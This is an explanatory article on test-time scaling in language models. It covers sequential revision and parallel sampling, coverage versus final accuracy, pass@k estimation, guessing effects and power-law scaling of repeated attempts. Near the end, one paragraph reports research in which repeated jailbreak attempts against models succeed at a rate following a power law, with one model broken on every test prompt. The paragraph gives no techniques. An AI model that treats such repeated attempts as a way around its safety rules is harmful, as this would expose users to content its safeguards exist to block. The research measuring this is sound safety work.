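# Sequential and parallel test-time scaling in language models, and the difference between coverage and final accuracy

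## What are sequential and parallel test-time scaling?

Test-time scaling means using more computation when a trained language model answers a question, without changing the model, to get a better answer. Sequential scaling uses the extra computation for reasoning or revisions that build on what the model has already written. Parallel scaling uses it for several independent attempts, and a rule then picks one answer to return. Either method can produce a correct answer along the way and still return a wrong one. Researchers therefore measure both coverage, the share of problems for which at least one output is correct, and final accuracy, the share for which the returned answer is correct.

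### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software that runs the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer ends. Each draw alters the odds for all the tokens after it, so one unlikely token near the start can lead to a different method and a different result. A user who asks the same question twice may get two different answers. (A setting called temperature makes the draws more or less random.)

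Models do better on many problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Generating each token takes computation, so a longer chain means more computation on the problem. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before replying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this training as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that succeed. According to the card, the training teaches models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

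Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, before anyone uses the model. Test-time computation is repeated for every question, but its benefit can depend on how the model was trained. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, considers a model trained on chains of at most 100,000 tokens and then allowed a million. In his view, the extra tokens did little for the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, and developers have only in the past year begun to build models that keep improving beyond the amounts used in training. The limit he describes applies to methods that a model learns in training, like the long chain of thought, whereas a user can apply voting over several answers to any model from outside.

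### Sequential scaling

The example for every method here is to find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 50 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The multiples of 3 add up to 408 and the multiples of 5 to 275, for a total of 683. That total counts 15, 30 and 45 twice, so subtracting their sum, 90, gives the correct answer of 593.

The simplest kind of sequential scaling is a longer chain of thought. Suppose a model's chain reaches the wrong answer, 683. With more tokens, the model may check a smaller case, the numbers up to 15, where adding the two lists gives 75 but adding the numbers one by one gives 60. That exposes the double counting, and the model corrects its answer to 593. It may also use another thousand tokens and return to 683.

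Users of a commercial model usually lengthen the chain through a setting, but researchers can also force the model to continue. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) cut the closing "final answer" off a model's solution, appended either "Wait" or "Alternatively" (whichever the model gave the higher probability as the next word), and let the model carry on. They repeated this for 40 further steps.

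The other kind of sequential scaling is revision. The model finishes an answer, and the system puts that answer back into the prompt and asks for a new one. Write $X$ for the question and $M(X)$ for the distribution of outputs that the model produces when its prompt contains only $X$. Then

$$Y_1 \sim M(X), \qquad Y_t \sim M(X, Y_1, \dots, Y_{t-1}) \quad \text{for } t = 2, \dots, T,$$

where the symbol $\sim$ means "is a random draw from". The system normally returns $Y_T$, the last output. On the example problem, $Y_1$ might be a full solution ending in 683. The second round starts from a prompt that holds the question and that solution, and it produces either a corrected solution or 683 again.

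Sequential systems differ in what they carry from one round to the next. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tests an "auto-regressive" version, which keeps every earlier solution in the prompt, and a "Markov" version, which keeps only the latest, so that $Y_t \sim M(X, Y_{t-1})$. The request for another round can simply be "Please re-answer." It can also tell the model to look for problems in its previous response or, for a programming task, include the error messages from running the code. In self-refine (Madaan and colleagues, 2023), the model critiques its answer and then revises it based on the critique.

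When a model revises its answer, the prompt often includes the earlier solution without the chain of thought that led to it, because the chains are so long. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its models from before GPT-5.6 drop the reasoning from earlier turns by default, while the GPT-5.6 models keep it where it is available. So the model may have its old answer but no record of the approaches it abandoned.

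The line between a longer chain and a revision is not sharp. A model often reaches a provisional answer partway through a chain of thought and then reconsiders it, which is effectively a revision. Zeng and colleagues wanted to study revisions inside ordinary chains but found it hard to tell exactly where the initial solution ended and the revision began, so they appended "Wait" instead.

### Parallel scaling

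In parallel scaling every attempt starts from the same prompt, and no attempt's prompt contains any part of another:

$$Y_1, Y_2, \dots, Y_N \sim M(X) \ \text{independently}, \qquad Y^* = \varphi(Y_1, \dots, Y_N).$$

Here $\varphi$ is the selector, the rule that turns $N$ outputs into one answer $Y^*$. The two most common selectors are majority vote and best-of-N.

Majority vote, also called self-consistency, returns the most common final answer among the attempts, even if it has less than half the votes. It requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, and does not use the reasoning behind them.

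Best-of-N scores every output with a scoring model or a test and returns the one with the highest score. It also works when no two outputs are alike, as with computer programs, but the accuracy of the score limits how well it can choose.

If the model attempts the example five times and gets 593, 683, 593, 543 and 593 (the 543 comes from leaving out the number 50), a majority vote returns 593, which is correct. If another five attempts give 683, 683, 593, 543 and 683, the vote returns 683, even though one attempt reached the correct answer. With best-of-N, the outcome depends on the scorer. A scorer that checks each solution both for numbers counted twice and for numbers left out would pick the lone 593, while one that gives higher scores to tidy, confident working might well pick a 683.

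Gu and colleagues used both selectors, depending on the task. Their mathematics questions have whole-number answers between 0 and 999, so they took a vote. For programming problems, they had the model Gemini 2.5 Flash write new tests modelled on each problem's example tests, then returned the program that passed the most tests, counting both the example tests and the new ones.

### Hybrids

Sequential and parallel scaling can be combined. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati et al., 2026) describes sequential, parallel and hybrid methods with three functions that act on a state, a list of $N$ outputs. One function produces the starting state, another turns each state into the next, and the last extracts an answer. Majority vote starts with many outputs and never updates them, so everything depends on how it extracts the answer. Revision keeps one output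 and repeatedly replaces it, and extracting the answer is trivial. A hybrid keeps many outputs and also replaces them.

Recursive self-aggregation, a method that Venkatraman and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a hybrid that Rance and colleagues tested. It starts with $N$ independent attempts. To make each output of the next round, the system picks $K$ outputs of the current round at random, puts them in the prompt with the question, and asks for a fresh answer:

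$$S_1^i \sim M(X), \qquad S_{t+1}^i \sim M(X, A_t^i),$$

where $S_t^i$ is output number $i$ in round $t$ and $A_t^i$ is the random handful that this particular prompt contains. After the last round the method returns one of the $N$ outputs at random, with no vote.

Suppose $N = 4$ and $K = 2$, and the first round on the example problem gives 683, 593, 683 and 543. A vote would return 683. In the second round, one prompt happens to contain a solution ending in 683 and the one ending in 593. The two answers differ by exactly 90, and with both workings in the prompt, the model has a good chance of tracing the difference to 15, 30 and 45. Another prompt contains the two solutions that end in 683, and the most likely output is 683 again. Over several rounds, a correct solution can spread through the pool, but a wrong one can too if it is common enough at the start or persuasive enough.

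### Four ways to count a budget

Any comparison of these methods has to give them the same budget, and there are several things one could hold equal.

The easiest way to measure test-time compute is to count answers. Rance and colleagues gave their parallel baseline 60 attempts, their revision methods 60 rounds, and recursive self-aggregation 5 rounds of 12 outputs, so that every method had 60 attempts at the problem. This is reasonable, but it leaves out some computation, because each revision in self-refine also needs a critique, which doesn't count as an attempt.

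Token counts reflect a system's computation more closely than answer counts do, and the same number of answers can take very different numbers of tokens. Gu and colleagues found that their models wrote much shorter chains of thought when the prompt included earlier solutions. In auto-regressive runs of up to eight solutions, the chains averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens. Comparing the two methods at equal numbers of answers therefore gave the sequential one less reasoning, though its prompts were longer, at up to 20,000 tokens.

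Parallel scaling can take less time than sequential scaling because independent attempts can run at once, while each revision has to wait for the one before. Cost depends roughly on the number of tokens, with different prices for input and output. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's prices as 10 dollars per million input tokens and 50 dollars per million output tokens.

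Suppose, then, that a user wants 60 outputs of 20,000 tokens each, with each one taking five minutes. Either way the output comes to 1.2 million tokens and costs 60 dollars. In parallel the job takes about five minutes, given enough hardware, and in sequence it takes five hours. If each round of the sequential run also rereads every earlier solution, at 1,500 tokens apiece, that adds about 2.7 million input tokens, or another 27 dollars at the standard rate. (OpenAI has separate rates for text it has cached, so the real bill would differ.)

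Different measures of compute can also give different results for a single model. OpenAI sells a fast mode for GPT-6 Astra that runs up to twice as fast at twice the price, so the same tokens can have two prices. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, estimates that Astra costs less per task than earlier models despite its higher price per token, and reports that it needed far fewer output tokens in several evaluations. A claim that one method beats another "at the same compute" means little unless we know which measure the experimenters held fixed.

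### From voting to reasoning models

Scoring many attempts and keeping the best is the older idea. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Cobbe and colleagues for best-of-N with a trained scoring model. Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting over chains of thought in a paper released in 2022 and published in 2023. Self-refine also appeared in 2023. Work on both approaches grew quickly in 2024. Brown and colleagues studied the effect of making a great many attempts at the same problem, and Snell and colleagues compared ways of using computation at test time. That September, OpenAI released o1, whose chains of thought were far longer than those of earlier models. Open-weight models, including QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, followed within months.

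By 2026 both kinds of scaling were ordinary product features. For sequential scaling, developers who use OpenAI's models can set a "reasoning effort" from none to max, though not every model accepts every level. A higher level generally means more reasoning before the reply. The reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which OpenAI bills as output even though developers can't read them.

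Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, closely matches the definition of parallel scaling above. In its cloud version, a programmer can request several attempts at one task with a single command-line option. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N*, explains that each attempt runs in its own isolated environment with its own series of tool calls, and that the best attempt is then selected. The code editor Cursor has a similar command, documented in Cursor's *Worktrees*, but it sends the task to several different models and gives each a separate copy of the code. Cursor therefore takes one draw from each of $M_1(X)$, $M_2(X)$ and so on, while Codex takes repeated draws from one $M(X)$. In Cursor, the user is the selector and picks a winner with the help of another agent's comments on the results.

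## What is coverage, and how is it measured?

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one output is correct. Take a set $D$ of problems with $N$ outputs each, and write $a_i^{(n)}$ for the final answer of output $n$ on problem $i$ and $a_i^*$ for the correct answer. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \mathbb{1}\{a_i^{(n)} = a_i^* \text{ for at least one } n \le N\},$$

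where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A problem adds the same amount whether one of its outputs is correct or all of them are. For $k$ independent attempts, coverage is equivalent to pass@k, a metric from research on code generation, as *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) notes.

The same outputs can also be used to calculate the share that are correct. This share estimates single-attempt accuracy, because each independent attempt is an answer the model might have given if asked only once. Loose descriptions such as "success rate over 16 attempts" could refer to either this share or coverage. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) defines coverage as the likelihood of generating at least one correct response, and a reader who skips over "at least one" would mistake it for single-attempt accuracy. The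 word "precision" can also be confusing. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses it for how often one can pick the correct outputs out of a collection, but many readers would take it to mean the share of outputs that are correct.

### Five problems, five outputs each

In the table below, a tick marks a correct output and each letter stands for a particular wrong answer, so two a's in the same row are the same wrong answer.

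| Problem | Outputs 1 to 5 | Correct outputs | Covered | Majority vote | Last output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | 5 | yes | right | right |
| 2 | a b ✓ ✓ ✓ | 3 | yes | right | right |
| 3 | a b ✓ ✓ c | 2 | yes | right | wrong |
| 4 | a a b ✓ a | 1 | yes | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | a a b a c | 0 | no | wrong | wrong |
| All | | 11 of 25 (44%) | 80% | 60% | 40% |

If these are independent attempts, the estimated single-attempt accuracy is 44%, coverage is 80%, and majority voting gives a final accuracy of 60%. If they are rounds of a sequential run that returns its last output, final accuracy is 40%.

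The vote gets problem 3 right with only two correct outputs, because the three wrong answers all differ. On problem 4 three outputs make the same mistake and outvote the correct one. Had the wrong answers to problem 3 agreed with each other, the vote would have lost that problem as well, while coverage and the share of correct outputs would have stayed exactly where they were. (Some papers count a vote as won only if more than half the outputs are correct. By that rule problem 3 fails, and voted accuracy is 40%.)

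Average accuracy per output, coverage and final accuracy can differ widely. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, drew 16 outputs for each of 441 hard geometry problems from a small model they had trained further for the task. Of the outputs, 24.2% were correct. Coverage was 68.9%, and final accuracy was 38.0% using a vote that weighted each output by a trained verifier's score.

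### Estimating pass@k

Making two attempts at every problem and calculating the share of problems with at least one correct attempt gives an estimate of pass@2 that depends heavily on luck. In the table, outputs 1 and 2 cover only problem 1, or 20%, while outputs 4 and 5 cover four problems, or 80%.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the estimator that most researchers now use. (The paper presents Codex, an early code-writing model whose name OpenAI later reused for its coding agent.) They generate $n$ outputs per problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c_i$ correct ones on problem $i$, and compute

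$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ outputs from $n$, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ in which every output is wrong. Five outputs form ten pairs, and the number of pairs with both outputs wrong is 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10 on problems 1 to 5. The problems score 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and pass@2 is their average, 60%. It equals the voted accuracy only by coincidence. The same formula gives 44% for $k = 1$ and 80% for $k = 5$, so single-attempt accuracy and coverage are both points on the pass@$k$ curve.

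The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated experiments. Any group of $k$ outputs consists of $k$ independent attempts, which all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The fraction in the formula averages over all such groups, so its expected value is also $(1-p)^k$.

Plugging each problem's observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$ underestimates pass@k. For the data in the table, this gives 56.8% for pass@2 instead of 60%. The formula amounts to drawing the $k$ outputs with replacement, so the same output can be drawn twice, which adds no new attempt. Chen and colleagues found that some of the shortfall remains even when $n$ is more than five times $k$, so a model can seem to improve simply because someone drew more samples from it.

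The other shortcut starts from the overall share of correct outputs and overstates coverage instead. With 44%, it gives $1 - 0.56^2$, or 68.6%, for two attempts and 94.5% for five. It treats the problems as equally hard, but many of the correct outputs are for problems that the model had already solved. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this calculation overstates coverage whenever success rates differ between problems. Yue and Qu measured 68.9% coverage after 16 attempts on their geometry problems, whereas a 24.2% success rate on every problem would imply 98.8%.

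The unbiased formula also needs $n$ to be fixed in advance. Suppose a system stops at its first correct output, on a problem where each attempt succeeds half the time. The fraction of its outputs that are correct could be 1/1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the average of those fractions is 69%, not 50%. *Test-Time Scaling for Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Aware Remasking* (2026) studies models that start from a blanked-out text and fill in the tokens over many passes. It reports plain coverage because its method drops a question once it has a correct answer, so different questions get different numbers of attempts.

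### Coverage over a sequential run

For a sequential run, a problem usually counts as covered if the answer was correct in any round. Zeng and colleagues measured coverage this way over 40 revisions and took the last revision as the final answer. Rance and colleagues also count a problem as covered if the run solved it at any point.

Coverage in the table is 20% after the first and second rounds, 60% after the third, and 80% after the fourth and fifth. The accuracy of the current answer is the same for the first four rounds, then drops to 40% because the last revision replaces correct answers to problems 3 and 4 with wrong ones. Coverage can't drop, because once a run has produced a correct answer, the problem stays covered even if every later round gets it wrong.

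The pass@k formula doesn't work here because it averages over all pairs of outputs, and the outputs of a sequential run aren't interchangeable. The fourth round, for example, is generated with the first three in context. The table contains only one two-round run per problem, rounds 1 and 2, and these runs cover 20% of the problems, not 60%. Getting a less noisy estimate requires repeating the whole run from the beginning.

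For hybrid methods, which combine sequential and parallel scaling, coverage also depends on which outputs are counted. Recursive self-aggregation, for example, produces 12 outputs in each of five rounds and returns one from the last round. Coverage can be measured over all 60 outputs, to show whether the run ever found a correct answer, or over the last 12, to show whether a correct answer was still available to return. Coverage over all 60 can be higher because correct answers from earlier rounds may be lost before the last one.

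### Why coverage is an upper bound

Computing coverage means checking every output against the answer key, which for a program is usually a set of tests. A system that answers a new question has no key to help it choose an output. If none of its outputs is correct, any output it returns is wrong, so its final accuracy can't exceed its coverage. The two are equal only if the selector picks a correct output whenever there is one. In the table, a selector that chose at random would average 44%, the vote gets 60%, and a perfect selector would get 80%.

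Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score best-of-k would get if an oracle with access to the tests picked the best program. They also measured selection without the oracle. A version of their model with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems in a single attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, coverage was 77.5%, but returning the program with the highest average token log-probability solved only 44.5%.

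The bound depends on the outputs, so comparing selectors is only fair if they all choose from the same ones. Yue and Qu freeze their pool of outputs before trying any selector on it. Every selector then has the same coverage, so any difference in final accuracy comes from the selection.

The bound doesn't apply to a system that writes a new answer after reading the old ones. Suppose two attempts at the earlier sum of multiples of 3 or 5 give 683 and 543. Both are wrong, so the pair's coverage is zero. A model that reads both solutions might find both mistakes and return the correct sum, 593. The bound holds again if we count this new answer as one more output.

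Errors in the answer key distort coverage as well. Brown and colleagues made 10,000 attempts with the model Llama-3-70B-Instruct at each of 128 grade-school mathematics problems. At least one attempt matched the answer key on every problem but one, and the key for that problem was wrong. Errors can also raise coverage. In SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, they found that 11.3% of the problems had flaky tests, which could pass a given fix on one run and fail it on the next. Each additional attempt at such a problem gives an incorrect fix another chance to pass.

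### Coverage by guessing

A model that guesses at random on a four-option multiple-choice question has a 25% chance of being correct. Over 16 independent guesses, the chance that at least one is correct is $1 - 0.75^{16}$, or 99%. On a set of such questions, the model would have about 99% coverage, but a majority vote over its guesses would still be right only 25% of the time.

How much guessing matters depends on the number of possible answers and the number of attempts. With all answers equally likely, the chance of at least one hit is (rounded):

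| Possible answers | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 42% | 97% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 9.5% | 100% |

The last row applies to the competition questions that Gu and colleagues used, which have answers from 0 to 999. On these questions, guessing barely affects coverage at 16 attempts but could account for all of it at 10,000. Real models don't guess uniformly, so these figures are rough.

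Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing different questions. *INFUSER* (2026), on a training method for reasoning, leaves pure multiple-choice tasks out of its pass@k study, and *ProxyThinker* (2025) computes pass@k only on the 114 questions without answer options in a visual mathematics set.

Guessing can inflate coverage even without multiple-choice questions. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a model on probability questions with numerical answers. After 8,192 attempts per question, the model had covered every question, but the test set contained only 30 different answers. Guessing at random among those 30 values would reach 99% coverage after 136 attempts.

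They propose measuring Cover@τ instead, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the outputs is correct. For the five problems above, Cover@0.2 is 80%, Cover@0.5 is 40% and Cover@0.8 is 20%. A pure guesser among four options has a success rate of 0.25 on every question, so its score falls to zero as soon as τ passes 0.25. Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ,

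$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau \, d\tau,$$

and as $k$ grows, the weight $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$ concentrates near $\tau = 0$. At large $k$, pass@k therefore mostly measures whether the model has any chance at all on a problem, however small.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. On a harder version of the probability questions, Dragoi and colleagues found that their starting model had higher pass@k at large budgets than versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. Its score dropped sharply when they required at least 2.5% of the outputs to be correct. When they required at least 80%, the starting model solved an average of 1.1% of problems across five kinds of mathematics problem, while the trained versions solved 11.9% to 23.3%.

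I don't think every rare success is a guess, though, and a threshold can't separate guesses from real solutions. A model that finds a real solution once in a hundred attempts has the same success rate as one that guesses the right answer once in a hundred.

 The only way to separate them is to read the reasoning.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Coverage normally counts a solution as correct if its final answer is right, even if the reasoning is flawed. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct-answer solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to the grade-school problems and found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them. They also graded 15 solutions to problems on which at most a tenth of the model's outputs were correct, where luck should matter most. Eleven were sound, one was not, and the other three belonged to the problem with the wrong answer key. Rare successes in this set were therefore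 mostly sound, and a strict threshold on the share of correct outputs would have excluded them.

Yue and Qu got a very different result on hard geometry. They took 195 covered problems, chose one solution with the correct answer for each, and asked GPT-5.4 whether the given facts supported the derivation, without telling it whether the answer was right. It judged 12 derivations supported, 181 refuted and two uncertain. Common faults included inventing relations and applying theorems where their conditions didn't hold. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked.

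These 195 solutions are not a random sample, so 12 in 195 doesn't estimate how many of the model's correct answers come from valid reasoning. The judge may also have been too harsh, since about 12% of its refutations depended on facts about the figure that the written description didn't specify. Most of the refutations would stand even if all of those were wrong. On problems like these, 68.9% coverage means that the model produced the right number at least once for 68.9% of the problems, and a user who needs a proof should expect a much lower rate.

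### Coverage reported as accuracy

Some papers report coverage as accuracy. For example, the 2026 study of diffusion language models uses a metric called "oracle-measured accuracy". A checker marks each response as the model produces it, and sampling stops at the first response that passes, which becomes the selected answer. A question therefore counts as solved if any response passes, which is the definition of coverage. The paper states this openly but still uses the label "accuracy" in its tables and graphs.

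Coverage should be labeled as such because it can be much higher than ordinary accuracy. On 500 competition mathematics problems, with the answer key as the checker, the accuracy reported for the study's baseline method with LLaDA-8B-Instruct rises from 54.8% with up to 10 attempts per question to 67.4% with up to 60. *Test-Time Scaling for Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Aware Remasking* cites published results for the same model and benchmark that range from about 26% to 42%, depending on the settings. Those results are ordinary accuracy, while 67.4% is coverage over up to 60 attempts, so they are not directly comparable. A system without the answer key would have to choose among its responses, and its accuracy could be much lower than 67.4%.

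Papers have used "solve" for both single-attempt accuracy and coverage since at least 2021. The abstract of that year's Codex paper reports that the model solves 28.8% of the problems, which is single-attempt accuracy, and that repeated sampling solves 70.2% with 100 samples per problem, which is coverage. When a paper's wording is unclear, readers can check how the system chose the answer that got credit. If the choice required the answer key, the figure is coverage.

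## Why does coverage keep rising while voted accuracy levels off?

Coverage keeps rising because each new attempt is another chance to solve a problem that the model seldom gets right. A majority vote returns the correct answer only if that answer is more common than every wrong one, and drawing more attempts doesn't make the model more likely to give it on each attempt. Brown and colleagues measured the gap between coverage and voted accuracy in 2024. They picked 128 problems at random from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempt each one 10,000 times. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts per problem to 98.44% with 10,000.

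The three selectors tested on the same outputs were a majority vote, best-of-N with a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer), and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The best accuracy among the three was 40.50% at 100 attempts and 41.41% at 10,000. The additional attempts produced a first correct answer on about 20 more of the 128 problems, but the best accuracy rose by only about one problem.

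Coverage also rose in almost every other experiment. Over 10,000 attempts per problem, Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on competitive programming problems, and the much smaller Pythia-160M's rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Lite with a single attempt at each and 56% within 250 attempts.

### One problem and a whole benchmark

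On a single problem, coverage after $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds. With $p = 0.2$, coverage is 20% after one attempt, 89% after ten and 98.8% after 20. Each attempt multiplies the chance that none has succeeded by 0.8, so this chance decays exponentially.

Coverage of a whole benchmark rises more slowly because some problems are much harder than others, as with the geometry problems earlier. On MATH, 27% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts are correct. If that were the success rate on every problem, ten attempts at each would cover 96% of them. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used the success rates measured on each problem and got 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, so making ten attempts at each of those adds little coverage.

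To see why coverage climbs slowly, suppose a benchmark has four groups of problems of equal size, with success rates of 50%, 5%, 0.5% and 0.05%.

| Attempts per problem | Coverage of the whole benchmark | Coverage if every problem had the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 36% | 78% |
| 100 | 61% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts covers roughly one more group of problems, so coverage gains about 24 points each time until no groups are left. On a graph with a logarithmic horizontal axis, this looks like a steady rise. But each step takes ten times as many attempts as the last, and correct answers are very rare on the newly covered problems.

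### The power law

Brown and colleagues found that measured curves often fit the formula

$$\log c \approx a k^{b},$$

where $c$ is coverage after $k$ attempts, and $a$ and $b$ are negative constants fitted to each model and benchmark. When coverage is high, $-\log c$ is almost equal to $1-c$, the share of problems still unsolved. The fit therefore means that the unsolved share shrinks like a power of $k$. Under exponential decay, halving the unsolved share takes a fixed number of extra attempts. Under a power law it takes a fixed multiple of the attempts already made.

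How can every problem follow an exponential and the average follow a power law? Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, first checked that the individual curves do fall exponentially, using the results of the Pythia models on the 128 MATH problems. They then traced the power law to the distribution of success rates across problems. After $k$ attempts, a model has probably solved the problems with $p$ well above $1/k$ and probably not those with $p$ well below it. The unsolved share is thus roughly the share of problems with success rates under $1/k$. If the density of success rates near zero looks like $Cp^{b-1}$, with $b$ now positive, that share is

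$$\int_0^{1/k} C p^{b-1}\,dp = \frac{C}{b}\,k^{-b},$$

which is a power law. The exact version in the paper has the same exponent and a slightly different constant. It also holds in reverse: apart from some technical conditions, a benchmark follows a power law only if its success rates pile up near zero in this way.

The Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, makes the calculation exact. Let a problem's success rate have density $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}/B(\alpha,\beta)$, where the Beta function $B(\alpha,\beta)$ makes the total probability 1. The expected share of problems unsolved after $n$ attempts is the average of $(1-p)^n$:

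$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\,dp = \frac{B(\alpha,\beta+n)}{B(\alpha,\beta)} = \frac{\Gamma(\beta+n)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+n)\,\Gamma(\beta)}.$$

The factor $(1-p)^n$ simply adds $n$ to the exponent of $(1-p)$, so the integral is another Beta function. The second step rewrites both with the gamma function $\Gamma$, which extends factorials to fractions. For large $n$, the two factors that contain $n$ together behave like $n^{-\alpha}$, so

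$$\text{unsolved share} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, all success rates are equally common and the unsolved share after $n$ attempts is exactly $1/(n+1)$. With a smaller $\alpha$, more problems have success rates near zero and coverage climbs more slowly, because halving the unsolved share takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many attempts.

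The formula fits real data well. Bay and Yearick measured how much the MATH problems differ in difficulty for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found a correlation of 0.48, where 0 means all problems are equally hard and 1 means the model solves each problem either always or never. Together with the 27% average accuracy, that implies $\alpha \approx 0.29$ and $\beta \approx 0.79$.

| Attempts per problem | Equally hard problems | Beta distribution | Measured |
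|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 59% | 61% |
| 100 | 100% | 79% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 94% | 98% |

The Beta curve is a few points too low, but it has the right shape and needs only the average success rate and one measure of spread. At $\alpha \approx 0.29$, halving the unsolved share takes about 11 times as many attempts.

The same correlation, $\rho$, limits how precisely repeated attempts can measure a model's average accuracy. For this purpose, $n$ attempts at one problem are equivalent to only $n/[1+(n-1)\rho]$ independent observations, which can't exceed $1/\rho$. When $\rho$ is 0.48, ten thousand attempts per problem are equivalent to about two independent observations. Adding problems is therefore a better way to make a benchmark score more precise.

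Not every curve follows a power law. Brown and colleagues found that a power law fit poorly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs. Schaeffer and colleagues also studied jailbreaking, in which someone repeatedly tries to make a model break its safety rules. For most models, the success rate over many tries followed a power law, but for Llama 3 8B it rose faster. Attackers had broken that model on every test prompt within their budget, so no nearly impossible prompts slowed the curve.

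These exceptions matter to anyone who wants to forecast coverage at 10,000 attempts from a few dozen. The usual method is to plot the early points on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line through them. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, object that the points are not independent, because they come from the same samples, and that some are much noisier than others. A power law may also appear only at large $k$, in which case the early points lie on a different line. Their method fits a Beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each problem. It uses most of the samples on the problems that look hardest, since whether an easy problem has a success rate of 25% or 75% hardly affects coverage at large $k$. With 10,000 samples for a whole benchmark, its forecasts were closer than those of earlier methods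 to the true curves, which were built from 10,000 samples per problem.

### Problems that no number of attempts solves

If a model has no chance at all on some share $\pi_0$ of the problems, coverage can't rise above $1-\pi_0$. Brown and colleagues note that a model which gives every possible text some probability would eventually solve everything, so on paper $\pi_0$ could be zero. That is little comfort if the wait is a billion attempts. (Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before each draw, which can make a correct solution truly impossible.)

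In practice, a problem counts as unsolvable when a model's success rate on it is far below one divided by the number of attempts. None of the eight Pythia models solved any competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts per problem. This doesn't show that their chance of success is zero, because a model that succeeds once in 5,000 attempts on average would still fail all 10,000 about 14% of the time.

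Switching to a different model helps only a little, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found that the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on 128 MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80, and that on 38 of those problems both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. Mixing their attempts gained 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if the two had failed independently. Of the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were not fixed by any of the 175 systems that developers had submitted.

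### What a vote converges on

A model might answer each of two problems correctly 20% of the time. On the first, it has a popular mistake, a single wrong answer that it gives 35% of the time, and the other 45% of its answers are spread over 45 wrong answers at 1% each. On the second, its mistakes are scattered over 80 wrong answers at 1% each. The table gives the chance that a vote returns the correct answer, with ties broken at random.

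| Attempts | Coverage, either problem | Vote correct, popular mistake | Vote correct, scattered mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 18% | 84% |
| 100 | 100% | 2% | 100% |

Whether the correct answer wins the vote depends on how many votes the most common wrong answer gets. After 100 attempts, the correct answer has about 20 votes on each problem. That is far more than any single wrong answer gets when the mistakes are scattered, but well short of the 35 votes that the popular mistake gets.

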